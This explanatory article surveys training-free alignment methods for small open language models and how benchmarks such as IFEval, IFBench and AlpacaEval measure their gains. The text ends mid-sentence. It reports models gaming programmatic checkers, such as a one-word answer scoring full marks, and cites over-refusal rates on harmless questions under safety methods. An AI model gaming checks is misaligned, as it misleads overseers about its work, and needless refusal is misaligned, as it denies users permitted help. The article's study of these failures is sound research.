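# Training-free alignment methods for small open language models and their measured gains

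## What does it mean to align a model without training it?

Training-free alignment methods make a language model's answers more useful or safer without training the model further. Developers normally turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it again, first on example answers and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. Some training-free methods instead reword the prompt. Others change the probabilities the model uses to pick each next word, the numbers passing through its network, or its stored weights. Still others generate several answers and keep one. Researchers often test these methods on small open models, which anyone can download and which have up to about 14 billion parameters.

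"Alignment" has a narrower sense in this literature than in most writing on AI safety, where it concerns the goals a system pursues. *SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2025) takes it to mean helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates functional alignment (the model does its tasks accurately and reliably) from normative alignment (safety, ethics and personal preferences). Many of the gains reported for small models concern only helpfulness and instruction-following. They mean that a judge, usually another language model, rated the answer better, or that a program confirmed it followed the instruction. A gain in helpfulness does not imply an equal gain in safety. Xia and Deng reported a far larger average gain in helpfulness than in harmlessness on the same eight models.

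### From prompt to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, or parameters, are the fixed numbers that training has left in the network. When a prompt comes in, the network combines it with the weights and produces activations, temporary numbers that represent the text so far. From the last of these it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

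P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the user chooses. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | "Paris" (logit 2) | "a" (logit 1) | "located" (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

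A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one shifts some of it to less likely tokens, but neither changes the ranking. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Decoding is this last step, which turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. These settings can vary even within a paper. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used greedy decoding for its LLaMA-based models and a repetition penalty of 1.15 for its Mistral-based ones. The same weights can produce quite different text under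 different settings, so if the decoding changes along with the method under test, its effect may be wrongly attributed to the method.

### Base models and instruct models

A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has tuned to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with two 405-billion-parameter models given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

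Two kinds of training account for most of this difference. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model prompts with good answers and adjusts its weights to make each next token of those answers more probable. Preference tuning works on whole answers. People or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the preferred one and away from the other. Often the developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then trains the language model to score higher. Lambert says preference tuning takes much more compute, data and time than fine-tuning. The reward score also only approximates what people want, so a model can learn to raise it without giving better answers. Lambert argues that preference tuning largely adds style, which is relevant to how much a prompt alone could achieve.

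An instruct model also expects its input in a chat template, a layout that puts markers around the user's turn. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) gave their chat models the question inside these markers and their base models the question alone. Two models given "the same prompt" may therefore receive different text.

In much of this research, "training-free" means without further training. Xia and Deng use "base model" for whatever model their method starts from, and all eight of theirs had already been tuned, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-13B. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their survey must be capable enough to respond to training-free techniques and may need fine-tuning first.

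### What counts as training-free

A method is training-free if it makes no gradient updates to the model it is meant to improve. A gradient update is one step of training, in which the computer works out how each weight affects the error on some examples and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Such a method can still use a helper that was trained, and many do. Pan and colleagues are looser still and describe aligning models "without heavily retraining" them. Four of the methods they include are borderline cases.

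Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use a trained reward model during decoding. At each step their program takes the k most probable next tokens, asks the reward model to score the text as it would stand with each of them added, and combines the two scores:

s(v) = LM(v) + w · r(text + v)

LM(v) is the language model's own score for token v, r is the reward and w is a weight that the user sets. The decoding doesn't change the language model, but it relies on a reward model that Khanov and colleagues trained on a dataset in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. This reward model agreed with the workers on 74.58% of held-out pairs, so the reward that steers every token is wrong on about a quarter of such comparisons. In the main experiments, the LLaMA-7B model they steered had also already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses from the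 same dataset. Khanov and colleagues repeated the test on the original LLaMA-7B and reported similar improvements.

Proxy-tuning, the method of Liu and colleagues, borrows a second tuned model. To steer the untuned Llama-2 13B, they run Llama-2-7B-Chat and its untuned 7B twin beside it and add the difference between the two small models' logits to those of the large one:

P = softmax(z₁₃B + z₇B-chat − z₇B)

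The 13B model's weights don't change, and the tuning comes from Meta's 7B chat model. Because the chat model can answer questions by itself, a fair test has to compare the combination with the 7B chat model alone as well as with the unmodified 13B model. Liu and colleagues report both comparisons. The method adds logits token by token, so all three models must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) does the addition at the byte level instead, and steers Llama-3.1-8B with OLMo2-1B-Instruct and its base version, which are from another model family.

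In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a separate model to rewrite prompts. They collected about 14,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt to request the qualities that made the better response better. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to do the same rewriting. The model that answers the rewritten prompt is unchanged, and can be a closed model available only through an API. Cheng and colleagues call the method training-free, while *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) lists it under "Trained Prompt Generators". Both labels are accurate, because the answering model is not trained but the system as a whole includes a model that is. The rewriter makes up a larger share of the system when the answering model is small, and when Llama-2-7B-Chat answers, the two models are the same size.

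Chat Vector changes the weights themselves, by subtraction and addition. Huang and colleagues subtract the weights of a base model from those of its chat version and add the difference, the chat vector, to a third model with the same architecture:

θ(new) = θ(target) + (θ(chat) − θ(base))

Adding the chat vector involves no gradient, but the vector is a long list of numbers that carries over all of the developer's fine-tuning and preference tuning. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues had also trained the target for another purpose, by continuing the pretraining of Llama-2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The chat vector then supplied the conversational behaviour. In some variants, they also trained the target to chat before adding the vector, by fine-tuning it on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses.

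In all four methods, the step that gives the method its name satisfies the definition, but it depends on training that someone has already done. Other papers define the term differently. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) describes the chat vector as training-free without qualification. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) reserves the term for a direction in the weights that researchers can find without any fine-tuned model, which would exclude the chat vector. The related term "inference-time alignment", which *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) contrasts with training-time alignment, describes when a method acts but not which trained components it uses. ARGS acts at inference time with a trained helper, while a chat vector is added before the model receives a prompt.

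A method can also rely on an already trained commercial model. Xia and Deng train nothing, but they use GPT-4.1 to score the model's first draft of each answer, and that score sets how strongly their method then shifts the probabilities. Their 7B models therefore depend on a much stronger closed model for every prompt.

### Where a method can intervene

Pan and colleagues sort training-free alignment methods into three stages. Pre-decoding methods act on the input, in-decoding methods on the computation that produces each token, and post-decoding methods on the finished output. For open models, a finer division by where each method intervenes is more useful because it shows what a user needs access to.

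| Place | What changes | Stage in the survey | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that the model reads | Pre-decoding | Rewritten prompts (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Token probabilities | The scores of the candidates for the next token | In-decoding | Proxy-tuning (Liu and colleagues) |
| Activations | The temporary numbers inside the network | In-decoding | Steering vectors |
| Weights | The stored parameters, once, before use | None of its own | Chat vector (Huang and colleagues) |
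| Finished drafts | Which answer the user gets, or its wording | Post-decoding | Best-of-N |

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push its output towards some property. Best-of-N, as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes it, generates N complete responses and returns the one that an external reward model scores highest.

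The survey has no suitable category for weight edits. It presents training-free methods as an alternative to modifying parameters, and it lists Chat Vector among methods that adjust activations during inference, although Huang and colleagues change the stored weights and then run the model normally. The difference matters in practice because a program must apply an activation edit at every step but a weight edit only once. Search methods are also hard to classify. Pan and colleagues classify TreeBoN as in-decoding because it discards weak drafts before they are complete, though it serves much the same purpose as best-of-N.

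### Why people use these methods, and what they cost

Pan and colleagues give three main reasons for aligning a model without training it. It lowers cost, it works on models whose weights are out of reach, and it does less damage to what the model already knows. The second reason matters little for small open models, whose weights can be downloaded. Someone using a closed model through an interface can usually change the prompt, process the answers, and perhaps see a few token probabilities; Liu and colleagues could get only the top five from GPT-3.5. Someone with the weights can intervene at all five places, including the activations and weights that users of a closed model can't edit, and can also use ordinary fine-tuning.

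Cost is a better reason to avoid training, though a weaker one than the literature sometimes suggests. Training-free methods often need no labelled data and no training runs, but fine-tuning a small model is also fairly cheap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 7B and 13B models on four large GPUs, whereas the 70B version took a cluster of 256 specialised chips. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training only a small set of added weights, called adapters, reduces the computation a good deal further. Avoiding data collection may well save more than avoiding the training itself.

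Reversibility is perhaps the most practical advantage of training-free alignment. Setting the reward weight w to zero returns ARGS to ordinary decoding, and a user can swap the reward model without retraining the language model. Users can similarly scale the logit shift in proxy-tuning, and a prompt is even easier to remove.

Evidence is mixed on whether training-free methods leave a model's other abilities intact. Pan and colleagues applied several safety methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat and counted how often it refused 753 harmless questions, using keywords to detect refusals. The untreated model refused 5.05% of them. A prompt with three worked examples raised the rate to 15.94%, and RA-LLM, a post-decoding safety check, raised it to 36.12%. SCANS, an activation method, lowered it to 0.80%. The only fine-tuning method in the comparison produced the highest rate, 54.44%. This result favours training-free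 methods, but one fine-tuning method tested on one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

Training-free methods save the computation needed for training, but they tend to use more resources for each answer. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) makes this criticism of decoding-time safety methods in general, and Pan and colleagues mark every category in their survey as inefficient in real time. A long prompt uses up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Best-of-N generates N full answers and scores them. ARGS calls its reward model k times for each token, and Khanov and colleagues used k = 10. Xia and Deng's method generates a complete first draft, sends it to GPT-4.1, and then computes two probability distributions for every token of the final answer, one with the alignment instruction and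 one without, although they write that it adds no computation.

Some of these drawbacks are greater for small models. Proxy-tuning slowed Llama-2 by a factor of about 2.4 at 13B but only 1.5 at 70B, because the two 7B helper models are a much larger addition to the smaller model. In a pilot run, Liu and colleagues spread the three models over three GPUs and brought the time down to roughly that of an ordinary tuned model. Serving one 13B model this way still requires holding 27 billion parameters in memory. Weight edits such as adding a chat vector avoid both problems because they leave the model's size and speed unchanged.

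## What do benchmarks that check instructions by program measure?

The gain from a training-free method is a difference between two benchmark scores, so its meaning depends on what the benchmark measures. Some benchmarks test only instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required keyword. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, IFEval. It uses programs to avoid human raters, who are slow and expensive, and model judges, which make mistakes. A program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time.

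### How IFEval works

IFEval has 541 prompts. Each combines an ordinary question or writing task with one to three constraints from 25 types, which cover keywords, length, language, capital letters, punctuation, layout and how an answer begins or ends. For example, the answer may have to use a certain word five times, contain no commas, or have exactly three bullet points. To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues added randomly chosen constraints to simple tasks, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited every prompt by hand.

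There are two ways to add up the results:

prompt-level accuracy = prompts whose answer meets every constraint / all prompts

instruction-level accuracy = constraints met / all constraints

Zhou and colleagues calculate a strict and a loose version of each of these, making four scores. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can be unfair. For example, if the answer has to end with a given sentence and the model bolds it, the asterisks that mark the bold text break the match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the answer and counts a constraint as met if any version meets it. These are the original and the seven versions made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of the three.

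Suppose a user asks for a short description of a lighthouse that contains no commas, includes the word "harbour" and ends with "Safe travels." The model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the first line, "The lighthouse guides boats into the harbour at night." on the second and "Safe travels." on the third. The answer meets two of the three constraints, because the first line contains a comma. Loose scoring removes that line, so the answer then meets all three. If the comma were in the middle line instead, loose scoring would not remove it.

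| Score for this one prompt | Comma in the first line | Comma in the middle line |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction-level strict | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Prompt-level loose | 100% | 0% |
| Instruction-level loose | 100% | 66.7% |

Loose scoring introduces errors of its own. An answer that exceeds its word limit may pass once the program drops the first line, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. The program also tests each constraint separately, so different constraints can pass on different versions of the answer, even if no single version meets them all.

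The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of method. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 76.89% at prompt level with strict scoring and 85.37% at instruction level with loose scoring, on the same answers. Prompt-level scores are lower because missing one constraint fails the whole prompt. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time, independently, would meet all the constraints in a three-constraint prompt only 72.9% of the time. Papers also report different scores. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) gives prompt-level loose accuracy, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) averages all four combinations of level and scoring. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports "instruction-level accuracy" but uses the term for the share of prompts with every constraint met, which Zhou and colleagues call prompt-level.

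### A perfect score for a useless answer

The program checks only whether a response meets the constraints, not whether it completes the task. In an extreme example from *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's Xinhai Revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received full marks.

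That model was Qwen2.5-7B, which Goldstein and colleagues had trained with the checking program's verdict as its reward. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) had released the training prompts for this purpose in a dataset called IFTrain. After 180 training steps, the model's median answer to unseen prompts of this kind had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, but its IFEval score still rose from 71.2% to 76.4%. Its score fell by 1.8 points on AdvancedIF and 0.8 points on ComplexBench, two broader tests that use a judge for at least some of their criteria. Those losses are small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that the gain on IFEval had carried over to these tests.

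Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own training runs. One model, asked to work out the best price for a flower shop while using certain keywords, just repeated the keywords in bold. They also trained a version of Tülu 3 8B with these rewards, which raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers, from 33.5% to 21.3%. When they added a reward model's score for the answer to the training signal, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but IFEval dropped to 86.1%.

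Training rewarded these models for exploiting the checker, so a model without that training is much less likely to answer in a single word. But the scoring has the same flaw for every model. If a method makes answers follow instructions more closely but also makes them less helpful, its IFEval gain is the same as if they had stayed just as helpful.

### Overfitting to known constraints

A benchmark with only 25 constraint types is also easy to train for. Pyatkin and colleagues point out that models as small as 2 billion parameters score above 80% on IFEval, and that developers commonly generate training data for instruction following. The Nemotron-4 340B technical report describes building such data from IFEval's list of constraints. A high score may therefore mean that a model has learned those 25 types and not the general skill.

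To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published IFBench in July 2025. They attached 58 new types of constraint to unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and people checked that every constraint suited its prompt. Some constraints are plausible requests, such as using a particular separator in a list. Others are closer to puzzles, such as writing every third word in French, including two statements for each question, or starting words with successive letters of the alphabet. The paper reports 300 prompts in the final benchmark, and the test file in Ai2's *IFBench* collection has 300 rows, but Stanford AIMS Lab's database page, *IFBench*, lists 294.

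Scores on IFBench were far lower. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%, and Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval. The small open models in the table had received only their developers' training.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.2% | 23.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
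| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 83.4% | 29.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6% | 26.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 31.3% | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4% | 28.9% | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, for comparison | 87.8% | 39.5% | Zhang and colleagues |

The gap between the two columns reflects IFBench's difficulty as well as overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so a model that had seen neither list would probably also do worse on it. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. When they added more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data, IFEval scores rose while IFBench scores changed less. Overfitting even showed up within a single type. For instance, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained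 on that range.

The ranking of models can also differ between IFEval and IFBench. In tests by the same team, Tülu 3 8B scores almost 8 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval but lower on IFBench.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears twice in the table because two teams got different results from the same weights, about 2 points apart on IFEval and 5 on IFBench. Differences in decoding or scoring may explain the gap. For IFBench, Ai2 generates answers at temperature 0 and generally reports prompt-level loose accuracy. Liquid AI, a model developer, reports the same kind of score but averages it over five answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. An unmodified model's score copied from another paper is therefore a poor baseline for measuring a gain.

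### Sections, conversations and agent instructions

IFEval prompts are short, and every constraint applies to a single answer as a whole. Later benchmarks relax these conditions in different ways, and most use a judge for at least some of the checking.

LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues published in October 2026, has 784 document-writing tasks. In most of them, the model receives an outline and each constraint applies to one section. For example, one section may have to be in German and another may have to contain a table. A program checks the language, keywords, emoji and letter case, and a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, checks whether each section covers the required content. A one-word answer would score close to zero. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.3%. GPT-5.5 averaged 96% on the tasks with sections but only 71% on the tasks where every constraint applied to the whole document,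 even though the whole-document tasks had far fewer constraints.

LIFT-Bench checks content, so it covers more of what makes an answer useful than IFEval does, but its judge is less reliable than a program. Goldstein and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 305 pairs of a constraint and an answer. The annotators rejected 78 of the answers, and the judge accepted 45 of those.

Multi-IF also checks instructions by program, but over several turns of conversation. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), it expands IFEval into 4,501 multi-turn dialogues in eight languages. The model has to keep following earlier instructions as the user adds new ones. In a separate test, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that performance fell as the number of instructions grew, whether they arrived all at once or turn by turn.

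*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow the long instructions that developers give to agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Its 707 instructions come from 50 real applications and average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. Some constraints apply only under a stated condition, and others govern how the model may call a tool. Depending on the constraint, a program, a judge or both check the result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met 53.6% of the constraints but followed only 19.9% of the instructions completely. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the figures were 46.8% and 11.5%. The best model in the study followed 27.2% of the instructions completely. Size made little difference on conditional constraints, where the 8B Llama model scored 36.6% and GPT-4o scored 35.1%.

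In May 2026, Ren and colleagues published scores on three of these tests for the same untreated models. The AgentIF column counts individual constraints.

| Model | IFEval | Multi-IF | AgentIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 43.6% | 31.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8% | 59.5% | 53.4% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7% | 48.4% | 57.4% |
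| Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.9% | 53.0% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, for comparison | 89.1% | 78.2% | 66.1% |

Among the small models, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has the best IFEval score but the second-worst Multi-IF score. A single benchmark that checks instructions by program therefore can't rank these models for every use, and it is unlikely to rank alignment methods any better.

### Reading a gain from a training-free method

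If the decoding settings and scoring stay the same, a large enough gain on IFEval is good evidence that the method makes the model obey these constraints more often. Unlike a win rate, it doesn't depend on a judge's taste or the choice of opponent. Chance alone gives a margin of error of about 3.7 points either way at a score of 74% on IFEval's 541 prompts, and about 5.2 points at 30% on IFBench's 300. Testing both versions of a model on the same prompts narrows this somewhat, but a gain of one or two points on a single run is still weak evidence. Pyatkin and colleagues' training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 14.4 points on IFEval and 14.6 on IFBench, and Ren and colleagues' training raised it by 4.7 on IFEval.

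The designer of a training-free method can overfit it to IFEval's 25 constraint types even though the method uses no gradient updates. They might write a prompt around the formats that appear in IFEval, build a steering vector for one type of constraint (a later section covers the IFEval gains from steering), or try several strengths and report whichever scored best. A gain on IFBench with settings chosen beforehand is much more convincing, because the constraints are new to both the designer and the model.

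Comparing strict and loose scores also helps. A prompt that only stops the model from opening with "Sure, here it is:" can raise the strict score and leave the loose one almost unchanged. That may be useful to someone who feeds the answers into another program, but the model hasn't become better at counting words or placing keywords. Results for each constraint type would show this more directly, and could also reveal side effects of decoding, such as a repetition penalty that makes it harder to use a keyword five times.

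These checks don't measure whether the answers became more useful, so a paper that claims better alignment needs a separate measure of quality on the same outputs. An unchanged IFEval score also doesn't mean that a method has failed. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data*, models fine-tuned on carefully selected examples improved on tests of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, where training on the full dataset worked better.

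## How does a test with a model as judge produce a win rate?

A simple program can check whether an answer meets a word limit, but not whether an explanation is clear or a travel plan is sensible. To measure these qualities cheaply, researchers give the answers to another language model, the judge, and count how often it picks them over competing answers. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are common tests of this type in work on small open models. Their designers compare the results with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers.

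### One AlpacaEval comparison, step by step

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which researchers at Stanford chose to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. Most are short requests. The average prompt is 165 characters long, according to EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks.

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper?" and the tested model is an 8B instruct model with a steering vector. In version 2.0, the current default, the comparison runs like this:

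1. The 8B model answers the prompt, with decoding settings that the researcher has chosen.
2. The program looks up the baseline's answer to the same prompt. The baseline is GPT-4 Preview 1106, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. Its answers are on file, so every tested model competes with the same 805 texts.
3. The program puts the two answers in random order, because judges can favour a position, and inserts them with the question into a fixed prompt that asks which is better.
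4. The judge, which AlpacaEval's leaderboard also lists as GPT-4 Preview 1106, replies with the label of one answer. The program reads the probability of each label as well as the choice. If the label of the 8B model's answer has a probability of 0.8, the 8B model gets 0.8 for this prompt and the baseline gets 0.2.
5. The program repeats this for all 805 prompts and averages the results. That average is the win rate.

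If the two answers are identical, each gets 0.5. Because the judge's preferences are probabilities, a model with a 30% win rate may not have won 30% of the prompts. It could have won about 242 prompts with certainty and lost the rest, or received 0.3 on every prompt and won none.

A full run costs less than $10 and takes a few minutes, so the test is convenient for trying out many settings. Its designers recommend it for that purpose but advise against relying on it for important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

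OpenAI released GPT-4 Preview 1106, the default judge and baseline for AlpacaEval 2.0, on 6 November 2023, and its *Deprecations* page says access ended on 26 March 2026. The page also lists the model among those due to shut down on 23 October 2026, but a developer replying to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* pointed out that the API no longer offered it. Researchers can still use the baseline because its answers are on file. They can't send new comparisons to the judge through OpenAI's API, so anyone who runs AlpacaEval 2.0 now has to choose another judge, and the results won't be comparable with older ones. As recently as February 2026, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard v0.1 as its main tests of a new training method.

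### MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

The other two tests use different prompts and ask the judge for a different kind of verdict.

| Test | Prompts | Default judge | Default baseline | What the judge gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Preview 1106 | GPT-4 Preview 1106 | A preference between 0 and 1 |
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | GPT-4 | None | A score from 1 to 10 for each turn |
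| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 Preview 1106 | GPT-4-0314 | One of five verdicts, in both orders |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini for the hard queries | One of five verdicts, in both orders |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes MT-Bench, a set of 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, reasoning, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge scores each answer separately, and the result is the average of the 160 scores. MT-Bench in this form doesn't produce a win rate because the judge doesn't compare a model's answers with another model's.

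For some questions, such as maths problems, the judge can also receive a reference solution. In a small trial, GPT-4 accepted a wrong maths answer in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a solution to compare with.

Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between two models and probably vary more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes. A gain of 0.1 on MT-Bench is 16 extra points across 160 answers, which could come from eight answers each rising by two points.

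Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. Arena, which runs the site, built v0.1 by sorting user queries into topics and rating the queries on seven qualities. It kept 250 topics with an average score of at least 6 out of 7, then drew two queries at random from each to get 500 prompts. Most are technical problems with a clear goal, so they are harder than AlpacaEval's prompts and less like casual use.

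The judge also works in more steps. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), it writes its own answer to the query, then analyses the two responses and gives a verdict. The five verdicts range from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". According to EvalScope, the judge compares the responses to each query twice, once in each order, so a full run takes 1,000 judgments. A judge that always chose the first answer would give each model one win per query, so their scores would be equal.

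With five possible verdicts, a "win rate" is no longer a simple count of wins. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page records each result between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.125. Averaging two verdicts would give those steps if the five levels counted as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On that scale, a model that narrowly wins every query would score 75%, not 100%. EvalScope calculates Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, from the comparisons. Two tools may therefore turn the same verdicts into different scores.

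Version 2.0 replaces the queries and adds the creative-writing set. The NeMo Skills toolkit uses o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, as the baseline for this version. Version 2.0 has the same problem as the older tests, because OpenAI set o3-mini's shutdown for 23 October 2026 and later announced that GPT-4.1 would follow on 14 January 2027.

### From verdicts to percentages

Papers summarise pairwise verdicts in two main ways:

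win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / all comparisons

net win rate = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

Take a model with 60 wins, 10 ties and 30 losses in 100 comparisons. Its win rate is (60 + 5) / 100 = 65%, and its net win rate is (60 − 30) / 100 = 30%. Equality is 50% on the first scale and 0% on the second. When ties count as half, the two are related by a simple formula:

net win rate = 2 × win rate − 100%

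A 5-point gain in win rate is therefore a 10-point gain in net win rate, so a paper that reports the net figure will seem to show twice the improvement. Some comparisons leave out ties, which gives 60 / 90 = 66.7% here.

The number of ties depends partly on the procedure. Zheng and colleagues showed their judge each pair in both orders. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Under this rule, an unreliable judge pulls every win rate towards 50%.

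A win rate also has a margin of error, because another set of prompts would have given a slightly different result. AlpacaEval reports this as a standard error:

standard error = s / √N

Here N is the number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of the preferences, a measure of how much they vary from prompt to prompt. If every comparison ends in a win or a loss, s is close to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. Near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, this gives

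√(0.5 × 0.5 / 805) = 0.0176

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, so it covers about 3.5 points on either side. In the example with 100 comparisons, the standard error is 4.5 points. On Arena-Hard's 500 hard queries it would be about 2.2 points near 50% if every query simply had a winner. It falls towards the ends of the scale, and a small model that wins 5% of AlpacaEval's prompts has a standard error of only about 0.8 points. For a net win rate, all these values double.

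In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026), for example, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Direct Nash Optimization, in which a stronger model rates the small model's answers and training favours the higher-rated ones. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with GPT-4o as both judge and baseline, the trained model won 388 comparisons, lost 416 and tied one. That is a win rate of 48.26%, with a standard error of 1.76 points, which Tsai and colleagues rightly conclude is not distinguishable from an even split.

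The gain from a training-free method is less certain than either of the two win rates used to calculate it. If these had independent errors of 1.8 points each, their difference would have an error of about 2.5 points, and only a gain of roughly 5 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance. A paired analysis usually gives a smaller error, because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Both versions answer the same prompts and are compared with the same baseline answers, so a researcher can subtract one preference from the other on each prompt and calculate the standard error of those differences.

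Neither calculation accounts for variation between runs. At a temperature above zero, a second run would produce different answers and probably a slightly different win rate.

### Length-controlled win rates

Model judges and people both tend to prefer longer answers. When AlpacaEval's designers collected human votes, annotators chose the longer of two answers 64% of the time if the lengths differed by more than 30 characters. The GPT-4 judge in the first version of the test did so 68% of the time. A rule that always chose the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators in 62.2% of cases, compared with 65.7% for a single annotator. Because the judge's preference for length was similar to people's, the designers originally made no correction for it.

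Asking a model for longer answers was an easy way to raise its score. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested several models with three prompts: the standard one, one asking for a concise answer and one asking for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise prompt (raw / length-controlled win rate) | Standard prompt (raw / length-controlled) | Detailed prompt (raw / length-controlled) |
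|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview 1106 | 22.9% / 41.9% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 64.3% / 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% / 18.2% | 15.7% / 25.3% | 24.4% / 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 7.4% / 15.8% | 9.2% / 19.3% | 12.8% / 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% / 4.5% | 2.6% / 5.9% | 2.9% / 6.8% |

With a single extra instruction to write longer answers, GPT-4 Preview beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time. A training-free method that only lengthened answers could show a similar gain.

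The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody rewrites or shortens the answers. Dubois and colleagues instead fit a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the probability of a win from several terms:

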